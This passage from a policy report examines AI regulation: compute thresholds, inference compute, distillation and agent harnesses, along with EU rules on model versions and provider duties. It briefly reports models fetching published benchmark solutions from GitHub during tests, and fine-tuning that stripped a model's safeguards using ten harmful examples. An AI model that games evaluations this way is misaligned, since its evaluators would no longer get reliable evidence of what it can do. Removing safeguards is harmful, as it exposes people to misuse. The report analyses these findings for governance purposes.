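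The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained above that threshold in 2024, so that the law would still apply if developers reached the same performance with less compute. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the final version dropped the capability test. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but not the dollar amounts.

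As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have raised the amount of compute a model needed before the law applied. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, so the cost test excludes no run of that size or larger. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If rental prices fell to match, the same run would cost $93 million a year later and $28 million after four years. By then the law would apply only to models trained with at least about 3.5×10^26 operations.

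Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. OpenAI's releases earlier that month made this objection more plausible.

### More capability from less pretraining

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Until then, developers had spent nearly all of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. For these models, OpenAI made much heavier use of reinforcement learning after pretraining. In this method, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers.

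Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods could let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance, without using more compute for later training. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for everything after it, so a model that once needed about 5×10^25 FLOP might need only 5.5×10^24. It would then fall below the EU's threshold without becoming less capable. The factor of ten is rough and varies by task, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at coding and search.

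The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clearer example in January 2025, because it published its figures. It used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into R1, which scored about the same as o1 on competition mathematics. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for pretraining, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of SB 1047's.

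Part of this effect may be temporary. Reinforcement learning used little compute because developers had done so little of it, and Epoch AI expected total training compute to grow again once reinforcement learning made up a large share of it. Caputo reported in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits, but *Trends in AI* still puts the growth in frontier training compute at fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning makes 10^25 or 10^26 the wrong threshold, but it still counts as training, so a legislator could choose a lower one.

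### Computation at the time of use

o1 also performs better when it uses more computation to answer a question, and lowering the training compute threshold would not address this. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2×10^11 operations for each token it generates, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2×10^14 operations and one of 10 million tokens takes 2×10^18. The longer answer uses 10,000 times as much computation with the same weights, and none of it counts as training compute.

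In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much this helps. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger token limits than usual. Every model ran in the same simple software and made ten attempts at each task. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

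| Test | Usual token limit | Limit in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
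| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the usual limits there were already high and the experiment less than doubled them. HealthBench is better evidence that some tasks do not benefit from higher limits, because a limit 625 times higher made almost no difference.

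The computer security results matter most for misuse. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models for which the institute had data were still improving at 50 million tokens. The models learned whether they had succeeded, as a real attacker usually would. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same kind of feedback raised the gain from 8.3 to 15.5 points. Newer models also scored higher at large token limits, so tests with small limits may increasingly understate what frontier models can do.

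More computation does not help indefinitely. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that agents make strong early gains on open-ended tasks, then benefit less from further computation, until starting several independent attempts would work better than continuing one. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models by training them. On the hardest test, about 14 million additional tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been due to chance.

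### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns from worked solutions that it might never have produced by itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Alibaba model, the resulting model solved 47 per cent.

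Alibaba had pretrained the model on about 18 trillion tokens, which gives 3.5×10^24 FLOP. If an average example had 5,000 tokens, each pass through DeepSeek's examples added 8×10^20 FLOP, or about 0.02 per cent. Training R1 took far more compute than these passes, but the Commission's rules don't count it towards the small model's total. A compute threshold can therefore cover a large model but miss a small one that has acquired much of its skill.

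### Tools and software around the model

A language model by itself only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs software, called a harness or scaffold, that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and shortens the history when it gets too long. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the capabilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from this software as well as from the model.

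Some comparisons seem to show that a model's score depends heavily on its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a set of software tasks in one harness and 34 per cent in another. But most such comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, and a model's score varies between runs even when the setup stays the same.

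In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and added the missing control by repeating runs with nothing changed. On 45 difficult software repairs, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median, the same share as simply rerunning them. No harness was best for every model, but a few combinations did differ. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue responses that had hit a length limit, and led by 14 points with another.

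The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness. On the same 45 tasks, the weakest model solved 10 to 15 and the strongest 36 to 38, depending on the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise attributes 2.7 per cent of the variation in outcomes to the model and 0.3 per cent to the harness, although the task accounts for much more than either.

Harnesses may also matter less as models improve. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent depending on the harness, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2 and 77.6 per cent. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds the same general trend, but *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) notes that the evidence suggests the opposite for open-ended programming work.

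These experiments mostly compare one competent harness with another. A poor one can still waste most of a model's ability. Liu and Han cite a case in which the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 per cent with a full one. The harness also determines what the model can reach. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in 71 per cent of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network, which changed the models' behaviour without changing their weights.

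How well a system follows rules can also depend on its harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving banks' conduct rules. One model handled 93.6 per cent correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1 per cent when the model had to search for the bank's policy. Another model performed about equally well in every harness. With so few models and cases, the evidence that the harness's effect differs between models is only suggestive.

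### What counts as training

Even if compute predicted capability perfectly, a law would still have to define it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that developers could answer in different ways:

- **Synthetic data:** whether to include the computation used to generate it, as the Commission does for a provider's private data.
- **Restarts and failures:** whether to count work that a developer repeats after a crash, or an experimental technique that brings no improvement. A run of 9×10^24 FLOP that repeats a fifth of its work has used 1.08×10^25, so the answer decides which side of the EU's line it falls on.
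- **Continual learning:** whether to count computation during use if a model keeps learning from it. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens a day for its customers. That takes 2×10^23 operations a day, so any popular model of this size would cross 10^25 in 50 days.
- **AI-designed models:** whether a small model should be covered because a covered model discovered its architecture, and what to do if human researchers also contributed or if the small model designs another.

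Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators can answer these questions. They object that the answers would need to be detailed, would soon be out of date and might differ between American states, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Developers would also have a reason to arrange their accounts to stay just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to spend time auditing training runs.

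### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Another 22 models were probably below that threshold, but their estimates were too uncertain to rule them out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

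Many of these compute figures are estimates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold the size of their models and datasets. Epoch AI often has to infer compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is somewhat circular, since the compute figure is meant to predict how capable a model is. Unlike outsiders, a regulator with legal powers can demand the actual figure.

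The number of models above compute thresholds will rise quickly if past trends continue. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with alternative scenarios of 61 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. These totals would be higher if each deployed variant counted as a separate model.

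Epoch AI thinks o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, although o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite its record amount of pretraining data. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover more and more unremarkable models and still miss some capable ones.

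### The defence of compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds admit that the thresholds are crude. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy, because it stands in for capability, which itself only stands in for risk. On this view, a threshold should select models for closer scrutiny, and what happens next should depend on the findings. Heim and Koessler call this an "initial filter" in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the main reason to use compute is that it makes potentially dangerous models easy to identify in advance.

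Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs €100,000. Testing every model would cost €20 million. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, testing costs €4 million and misses one dangerous model. Testing the 31 harmless models takes some time and money, which is tolerable. Now suppose distillation and reinforcement learning become common, and the 40 models selected include only six of the dangerous ones. Testing still costs €4 million, but four dangerous models go untested.

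The defence of compute thresholds as a filter is convincing against the complaint that they cover harmless models, but much weaker against the complaint that they miss dangerous ones. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes the second complaint, arguing that the numbers are arbitrary and that more efficient training methods will make them ineffective. Regulators therefore need another way to cover dangerous models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models. SB 1047 originally included a capability test that could cover them, but the final version dropped it.

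Regulators also have to keep the filter up to date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial computers soon passed the limit, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years.

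### Capability, reach and cost as triggers

Testing directly for dangerous capabilities is the obvious alternative, but it would come late and discourage developers from looking for them. If a law applied only to models with a known dangerous capability, a developer could avoid the risk of coming under the law by not looking for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on large developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Government testing would reduce the problem, but only if the government had enough experts to test every plausible model.

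McFadyen and colleagues' results add a practical difficulty, because a model might score below a legal limit with 64,000 tokens and above it with 5 million. The law would have to specify how many tokens and attempts a test allows, and which tools. A dangerous model would pass if the test allowed too little, while allowing a great deal would make each test expensive, and a criminal with a modest budget might never get comparable results.

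Reach, measured by the number of users, is a useful guide to harms that grow with use, such as a widespread error in hiring, but it misses unreleased models.

A cost threshold is easy to understand and spares small firms, but it can miss capable models that distillation has made cheap. Under SB 1047, developers would also have assessed their own costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on a firm's total annual spending on AI research, so designation would depend on the firm rather than the model.

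The Institute for Law & AI also considers a trigger based on novelty. American law already treats new chemicals differently from those on an official list, and a regulator could similarly concentrate on models whose capabilities nobody yet understands. Models would leave this group as they became familiar, which would stop it from growing indefinitely. But someone would have to decide which models counted as new, and the easiest test might be their training compute.

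### Whether the model is still the right unit

The model can still be the right unit to designate even if training compute is a poor trigger. Distillation and reinforcement learning put new capabilities into the weights, where the developer can test for them and sometimes remove them. If a law misses a small model with dangerous capabilities, legislators could choose a better trigger and still classify models.

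The compute used when a model runs is a more serious problem for designating individual models, because the same weights can do different things depending on who runs them and how much compute they use. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A regulator cannot answer that question by classifying each small model separately.

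Control over this computation also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can limit the number of tokens and watch for suspicious use, but if it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them sets the limit. Requiring the developer to test the model before release is useful in both cases, but the tests cover only the conditions the developer thought to try.

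How much this weakens the case for designating models depends on the risk. Liu and Han's results suggest that if competent firms build similar tools, a developer's tests in one good harness will give a fair idea of how well the model performs in others. In that case, the model is still the best single predictor of a system's capability, though it is a much worse predictor of what the system will have permission to do.

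In the running example, Firm A's model would have been exempt under both the executive order and SB 1047. Suppose Firm C raises its purchasing agent's token limit from 64,000 to 5 million and lets it pay suppliers without asking the retailer. The agent may negotiate better, but it may also be able to do more damage before anyone notices. Neither change affects the training compute of Firm A's model, so the model's status under any threshold based on training compute would stay the same.

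## The EU decides where a model ends and who its provider is, 2025

A developer may release a dozen versions of a model in a year, and other firms may then modify each one. A law that classifies models has to settle which versions count as one model and who is responsible for each of them. The AI Act left much of this open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, cont ​ain the main answers. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission relies on them when it enforces the rules. A voluntary code of practice from the same month describes how providers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties, and its safety chapter covers much more than the model's weights.

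### Which versions count as one model

The Commission first had to decide what makes a model general-purpose. Its working test is whether the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow job.

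Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run. Any further development by the provider, or by someone it pays to act on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. If a provider tunes its model for programming, compresses it to run on cheaper chips and later adds more reinforcement learning, the Commission still treats the result as one model. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously throughout these changes.

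This broad reading prevents providers from staying under the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by splitting training across stages or models. Suppose pretraining takes 8×10^24 FLOP and the provider adds 3×10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1×10^25 does, and the provider must then notify the Commission. If a developer merges two models by averaging their weights, and each took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2×10^25.

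As a side effect, the same reading gives some providers more time to comply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies this deadline to such a model throughout its life. A provider that released a model in July 2025 could therefore keep improving it for two years before having to comply, while a competitor that released a similar model a month later had to comply at once.

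The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make it unclear where a model ends, but they give no test for when a small model distilled from a large one is a new model. If it is the same model, it shares the large model's classification, whereas as a new model it may well fall below the threshold on its own training compute.

The code of practice deals with versions more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's safety rules, generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the most widely used ones, and those with few or no safeguards. A provider that has signed the code therefore cannot comply by testing only the safeguarded version it sells to the public.

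### When a model arrives inside another firm's product

A firm can be a model's provider without training the model itself. If a supermarket chain pays a laboratory to build a model and then offers it under the chain's own brand, the chain is the provider. A website that hosts someone else's model for download is not that model's provider. If a consortium builds a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission would look at each case.

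A provider can place a model on the market by offering downloads, selling access through its servers or building the model into an app. A model can also count as placed on the market without leaving the firm, if the firm uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to assess loan applications would be a provider, even though its customers never used the model directly.

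A developer that supplies its model to an integrator in the EU is the provider of the model, and the integrator may be the provider of an AI system. An American developer that supplies its model only to American firms is still the model's provider if one of those firms sells a product containing it in the EU, because the Commission considers the model to have entered the EU market inside the product. The developer can avoid being the provider by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU. An integrator that brings the model in anyway becomes its provider.

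Suppose Firm A had excluded the EU in its licence, but Firm C built its purchasing agent directly on A's model and sold it to European retailers. C would have the Article 55 duties for a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. It would have to document training it had not carried out and reduce risks in weights it might not be able to change. C probably could not comply, so the rule is more useful as a deterrent than as a way of getting the risks assessed. But without the rule, a developer could escape the Act by adding one line to its licence, even while other firms sold products built on its model in the EU.

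Excluding the EU only partly probably does not stop a developer from being a model's provider there. Meta's 2024 licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, but it let European customers use products that contained those models. Such a licence lets the models reach the EU market inside products, so Meta would probably remain their provider.

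### The one-third rule

The Act's recitals mention that a firm may modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that firm becomes a provider. The Commission considers the firm a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

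In the running example, Firm A trained its model with 5×10^25 FLOP and Firm B fine-tuned it with 4×10^24. The line for B is

(5 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

B used less than a quarter of what it would take to reach the line, so B is not a provider.

The result changes if B does not have A's figure. The guidelines contain a substitute line for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's compute, for instance because its provider has not disclosed it, and that also cannot estimate it. Both conditions must hold. If the original model has systemic risk, the substitute is a third of the Act's threshold:

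(1 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

B's 4×10^24 is above this threshold, so the same fine-tuning of the same model would make B a provider. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a third of 10^23.

B may well not know the model's training compute, since the Act does not oblige A to disclose it to B. In its FAQ, the European Commission lists computational resources as part of the documentation for the authorities. The documentation for integrators includes the number of parameters but not the training compute.

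Still, B would need only a rough estimate. Its 4×10^24 FLOP is less than a third of A's compute if A used more than 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If A's model has 500 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, the usual formula puts A's compute above that figure when the training data exceeds 4 trillion tokens. B could be fairly sure that a leading model was trained on more than that, even if it could not tell whether the true number was 10 trillion or 20 trillion.

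For any model above 10^25 FLOP, the substitute threshold is lower than the real one, so the modifier never benefits from not knowing the figure. B therefore has a good reason to ask A for it. By staying silent, A could also leave a less resourceful customer with duties it would not otherwise have.

The Commission chose a relative line because changing a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one. Its reasoning can be written out using the formula for training compute. If B trains all of A's parameters, P, on D_B tokens, and A trained them on D_A tokens, then

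B's compute ÷ A's compute ≈ (6 × P × D_B) ÷ (6 × P × D_A) = D_B ÷ D_A.

Because the model's size cancels out, a modifier in effect becomes a provider when it trains the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion tokens.

The amount of text used is a poor measure of fine-tuning's effect on safety. Qi and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A threshold set at a third of the original compute, or even a thousandth, would miss that change.

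The Commission could in principle still treat such a modifier as a provider, because the test is whether systemic risk changes significantly, and the compute figure is only an indication of that. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third figure as though it were the whole test, and a small firm would reasonably rely on the FAQ. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach that threshold, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

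The Commission's account of what the original provider can foresee justifies the rule more convincingly. The Commission argues that A cannot reasonably anticipate how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that A can be expected to anticipate the effects of smaller modifications. That is realistic for a well-known danger such as the removal of safeguards, which A can try for itself before release. It is much less realistic for Firm B's fine-tuning, which made the model too likely to treat shortage warnings as true, because A knows nothing about B's training data and has little reason to test for that fault.

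### What Firm B would owe as a provider

If B did become a provider, its ordinary duties would cover only its own contribution. It would document the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content would cover only the data it had added. If B were based outside the EU, it would also need an authorised representative there.

Because A's model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version has high-impact capabilities too. B would have to notify the Commission and report its compute to two significant figures, though the estimate may be off by up to 30 per cent. B would then have the heavier Article 55 duties for its version.

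It is unclear whether these heavier duties are also limited to the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a modifier's obligations as limited in this way. The guidelines themselves state that limit for documentation and copyright but do not repeat it for systemic risk. A narrow reading would reduce B's duties, but it is hard to see how B, by examining only what it had added, could judge whether its version might help someone attack a power grid.

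The safety chapter's chairs said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, so it was not written with a firm like B in mind. Small firms may give less detail in their reports, and a signatory may do less testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. But to qualify for less testing, B would need to know a good deal about the design, capabilities and safeguards of A's model.

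### Small changes that add up

The guidelines do not add together the changes that different firms make. Suppose four more firms fine-tune the model after B, each starting from the previous firm's version and using 4×10^24 FLOP. Together the five firms have used 2×10^25 FLOP, or 40 per cent of A's compute. None of them is a provider under the compute test, and the last version may behave very differently from the model that A tested. A single firm that did all of this work would have passed the one-third threshold and become a provider. If A had done it, the result would still be A's model, and A would have to keep assessing it.

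Successive modifications can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold without giving anyone the duties. For example, one firm might train a model with 8×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and another might modify it using 2.5×10^24 more. The modified model has then had 1.05×10^25 FLOP of training, which is above the threshold. But the original provider's own model is still below it, and the second firm is not a provider on the compute test because it added just under a third of the original compute. A single developer that used the same total would have to notify the Commission.

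The result could depend on how B gets access to the model. The guidelines note that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If B sends its data to A, and A's servers run the fine-tuning and keep the new weights, the Commission might regard A as the modifier. B's version would then be part of A's model, and A would have to include it in its risk assessment. If B downloads the weights and trains them itself, B is the modifier.

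A rule that added up the changes would be hard to write. The last firm in the chain would need to know what every earlier firm had done, and a small change of its own could leave it with the duties for all of it. A lighter rule would require each modifier to pass on a short record of its data and tests. Firms can already agree to this by contract, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses how providers and licensees might divide compliance work. But a contract binds only the firms that sign it, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may never negotiate one.

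### How the code of practice reaches beyond the weights

According to its recitals, the safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but a provider's assessment should take account of the system around the model, the software others may build it into and the computing resources available when it runs, where these are reasonably foreseeable. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55.

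This widens the provider's duty. Before release, the provider has to test the model with tools and software like those it expects people to use with it. These include software that other firms already use with similar models, if the provider knows about it and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. The tests must also match what a relevant attacker could get out of the model. This partly addresses the problem in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, where the same model scored much higher with a larger token limit.

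The provider then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the risks acceptable and states its assumptions about how others will integrate the model. It must update the report if those assumptions no longer hold. The chapter's examples include access to new tools, more computation during use, and a material change in how other systems use the model. For its most capable models, the provider must generally send an update at least every six months.

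The code could therefore cover changes that a training-compute threshold does not, such as Firm C raising its agent's token limit or letting it pay suppliers without approval. If many customers made similar changes, A might have to reassess its model and revise its report. However, the deadline is a reasonable time after A becomes aware of the change, so A may not have to do anything if C tells nobody.

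After release, the provider must monitor the model, including in any chatbot or agent it runs on the model itself. For other firms' products, the chapter suggests methods such as collecting feedback from users, talking to people the model affects and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. None of these methods is compulsory in itself.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the chapter also lists collusion and failures of coordination with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. The chapter includes the number of business users as another source, and economic security as an example of what might be at stake. Firm A should therefore at least consider what could happen if hundreds of copies of its model dealt with other firms' agents in the same market. It could still conclude that the danger is not specific to high-impact capabilities and stop there. The only risks that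 providers must always assess are the four that the code specifies, and a rush to order stock is not one of them.

Commitment 8 of the chapter concerns the people inside the provider. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles:

- overseeing the whole process, for example through a risk committee of the board;
- owning the risk, which should fall to the executives who run research or products;
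- supporting and monitoring the work, under an executive such as a chief risk officer who does not also run research or products;
- giving assurance that the process works, for example through internal audit.

Firms may divide these roles differently, but a provider that follows the example arrangement can presume that it has met the requirement. Providers must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report dated 28 October, concentrates on the division of roles because it finds that this most needs clarifying. It compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers providers a detailed checklist.

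Commitment 8 gives a rule triggered by a model some features of firm-level regulation, much as banks have long separated the people who take risks from those who check them. But all four of its roles are inside the provider, and the code has no equivalent for Firm C, where somebody decides how much money the agent can spend. The chapter also lets a provider write one report on several models if its assessment of one makes no sense without the others. That could help with Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two models that are alarming only in combination, provided at least one of them is in the systemic-risk class.

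### What integrators learn, and what they can keep to themselves

Article 53(1)(b) of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that intend to build AI systems on it. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide for education technology firms that reproduces the law as of July 2026, calls this provision the most important one for them. According to the European Commission, the provider must supply the documentation proactively and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and size, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Open-source providers are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

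In the running example, firm C builds its agent on B's version of A's model, and this duty does not cover the changes C most needs to know about. A must document its own model but does not know what B did to it. B knows, but it is not a provider, so the model rules do not require it to tell C anything. C could receive a thorough description of A's original model with no mention of the training that made B's version treat shortage warnings as true. C would have to get that information by contract or find the fault through its own tests.

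Integrators have to tell model providers very little. The model rules do not require an integrator to tell the provider what it has built, which tools it has connected, how many customers it has or what has gone wrong. The code requires a signatory to document how others integrate its model only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The signatory must tell integrators and users about any channels for reporting serious incidents, but neither group has to use them.

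The deadlines for incident reports therefore depend on what the provider hears. Under the code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. If the 300 retailers blame the market and C never contacts A, no deadline starts for A.

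Providers can fill part of this gap through their terms of service. A provider that hosts its model can also see the requests that pass through its servers. Orrick expects original providers to consider adding licence terms that would require modifiers to share performance information. Integrators have good reasons to resist, because the provider may also be a competitor and the details of how they use the model may be their most valuable trade secret.

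An integrator's one formal power over the provider is to complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the Act. A complaint is more useful when documentation is missing than when the documentation is accurate but describes a different version of the model.

### What the high-risk rules will pick up

The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems were meant to deal with the risks of applying a model to a particular use. As in the 2021 draft, they depend on the system's intended purpose and put most duties on its provider. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

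These duties do not apply yet. The EU's governments gave final approval to a set of amendments on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2026, so for at least sixteen months it can act against a model's maker while nobody has the high-risk duties for what others build on the model.

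Once the rules apply, they will fill some of the gaps. If Firm C sold a hiring tool, it would have to test the tool for unfair rejections, wherever in the chain the fault arose. It would also be entitled to a written agreement with its component suppliers, giving it a claim to information from B. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that a firm which modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider, and that suppliers outside the high-risk category may then have to support that firm. A retailer that started using C's purchasing agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs could become the new provider in this way.

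The purchasing agent itself would not be covered, because ordering stock is not on the list of high-risk uses. The table shows who would have to assess different faults, assuming B is below the one-third line and A has signed the code.

| What goes wrong | Under the model rules | Under the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| A's model gives substantial help with a cyberattack | Firm A | Nobody, because there is no high-risk use |
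| B's fine-tuning makes the model believe false warnings | Probably nobody | Nobody, although C would have to if it sold a hiring tool |
| C lets the agent pay suppliers without approval | Firm A, if it learns of such changes and they affect systemic risk | Nobody |
| A retailer uses the agent to rank job applicants | Probably nobody | The retailer, as the new provider |
| 300 retailers order the same goods at once | Probably nobody | Nobody |

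Intended purpose also becomes harder to establish as products become more general, a difficulty CERRE notes for both general-purpose and agentic systems. C might describe its agent as an assistant for "running a shop", which could include ordering stock, answering customers and arranging staff shifts. Only some of these tasks are likely to be high-risk, and the agent may move between them in a single session.

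Putting ordering agents on the high-risk list would help with some faults. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards may not be enough when they are irreversible, such as payments, so a person or a control system may have to intervene while the agent is working. A spending limit or a pause before large orders would be an obvious precaution for C's agent. The paper also cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

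A shop manager who had to approve each order would be in this position. The manager would see a shortage warning, a rising price and a sensible proposal to buy early, and would probably approve it, as would the managers at the other 299 shops. Firm C might notice the pattern in its logs, but the Act does not require the firm to look for it unless ordering stock becomes a high-risk use.

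## American states designate large developers, 2025 and 2026

The EU's rules first identify a model, then its provider. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that put the most extensive duties on large developers, although all three still use training compute to identify them. The argument for making the firm the unit of designation comes mainly from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who published it in July 2025, after the veto of SB 1047 and before California's next frontier AI law.

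### Why start with the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case partly on dangers that are not properties of any model, such as the theft of a secret training method. Legislators who tried to regulate dangerous training methods directly would have to describe them in advance, and the description might help a foreign government.

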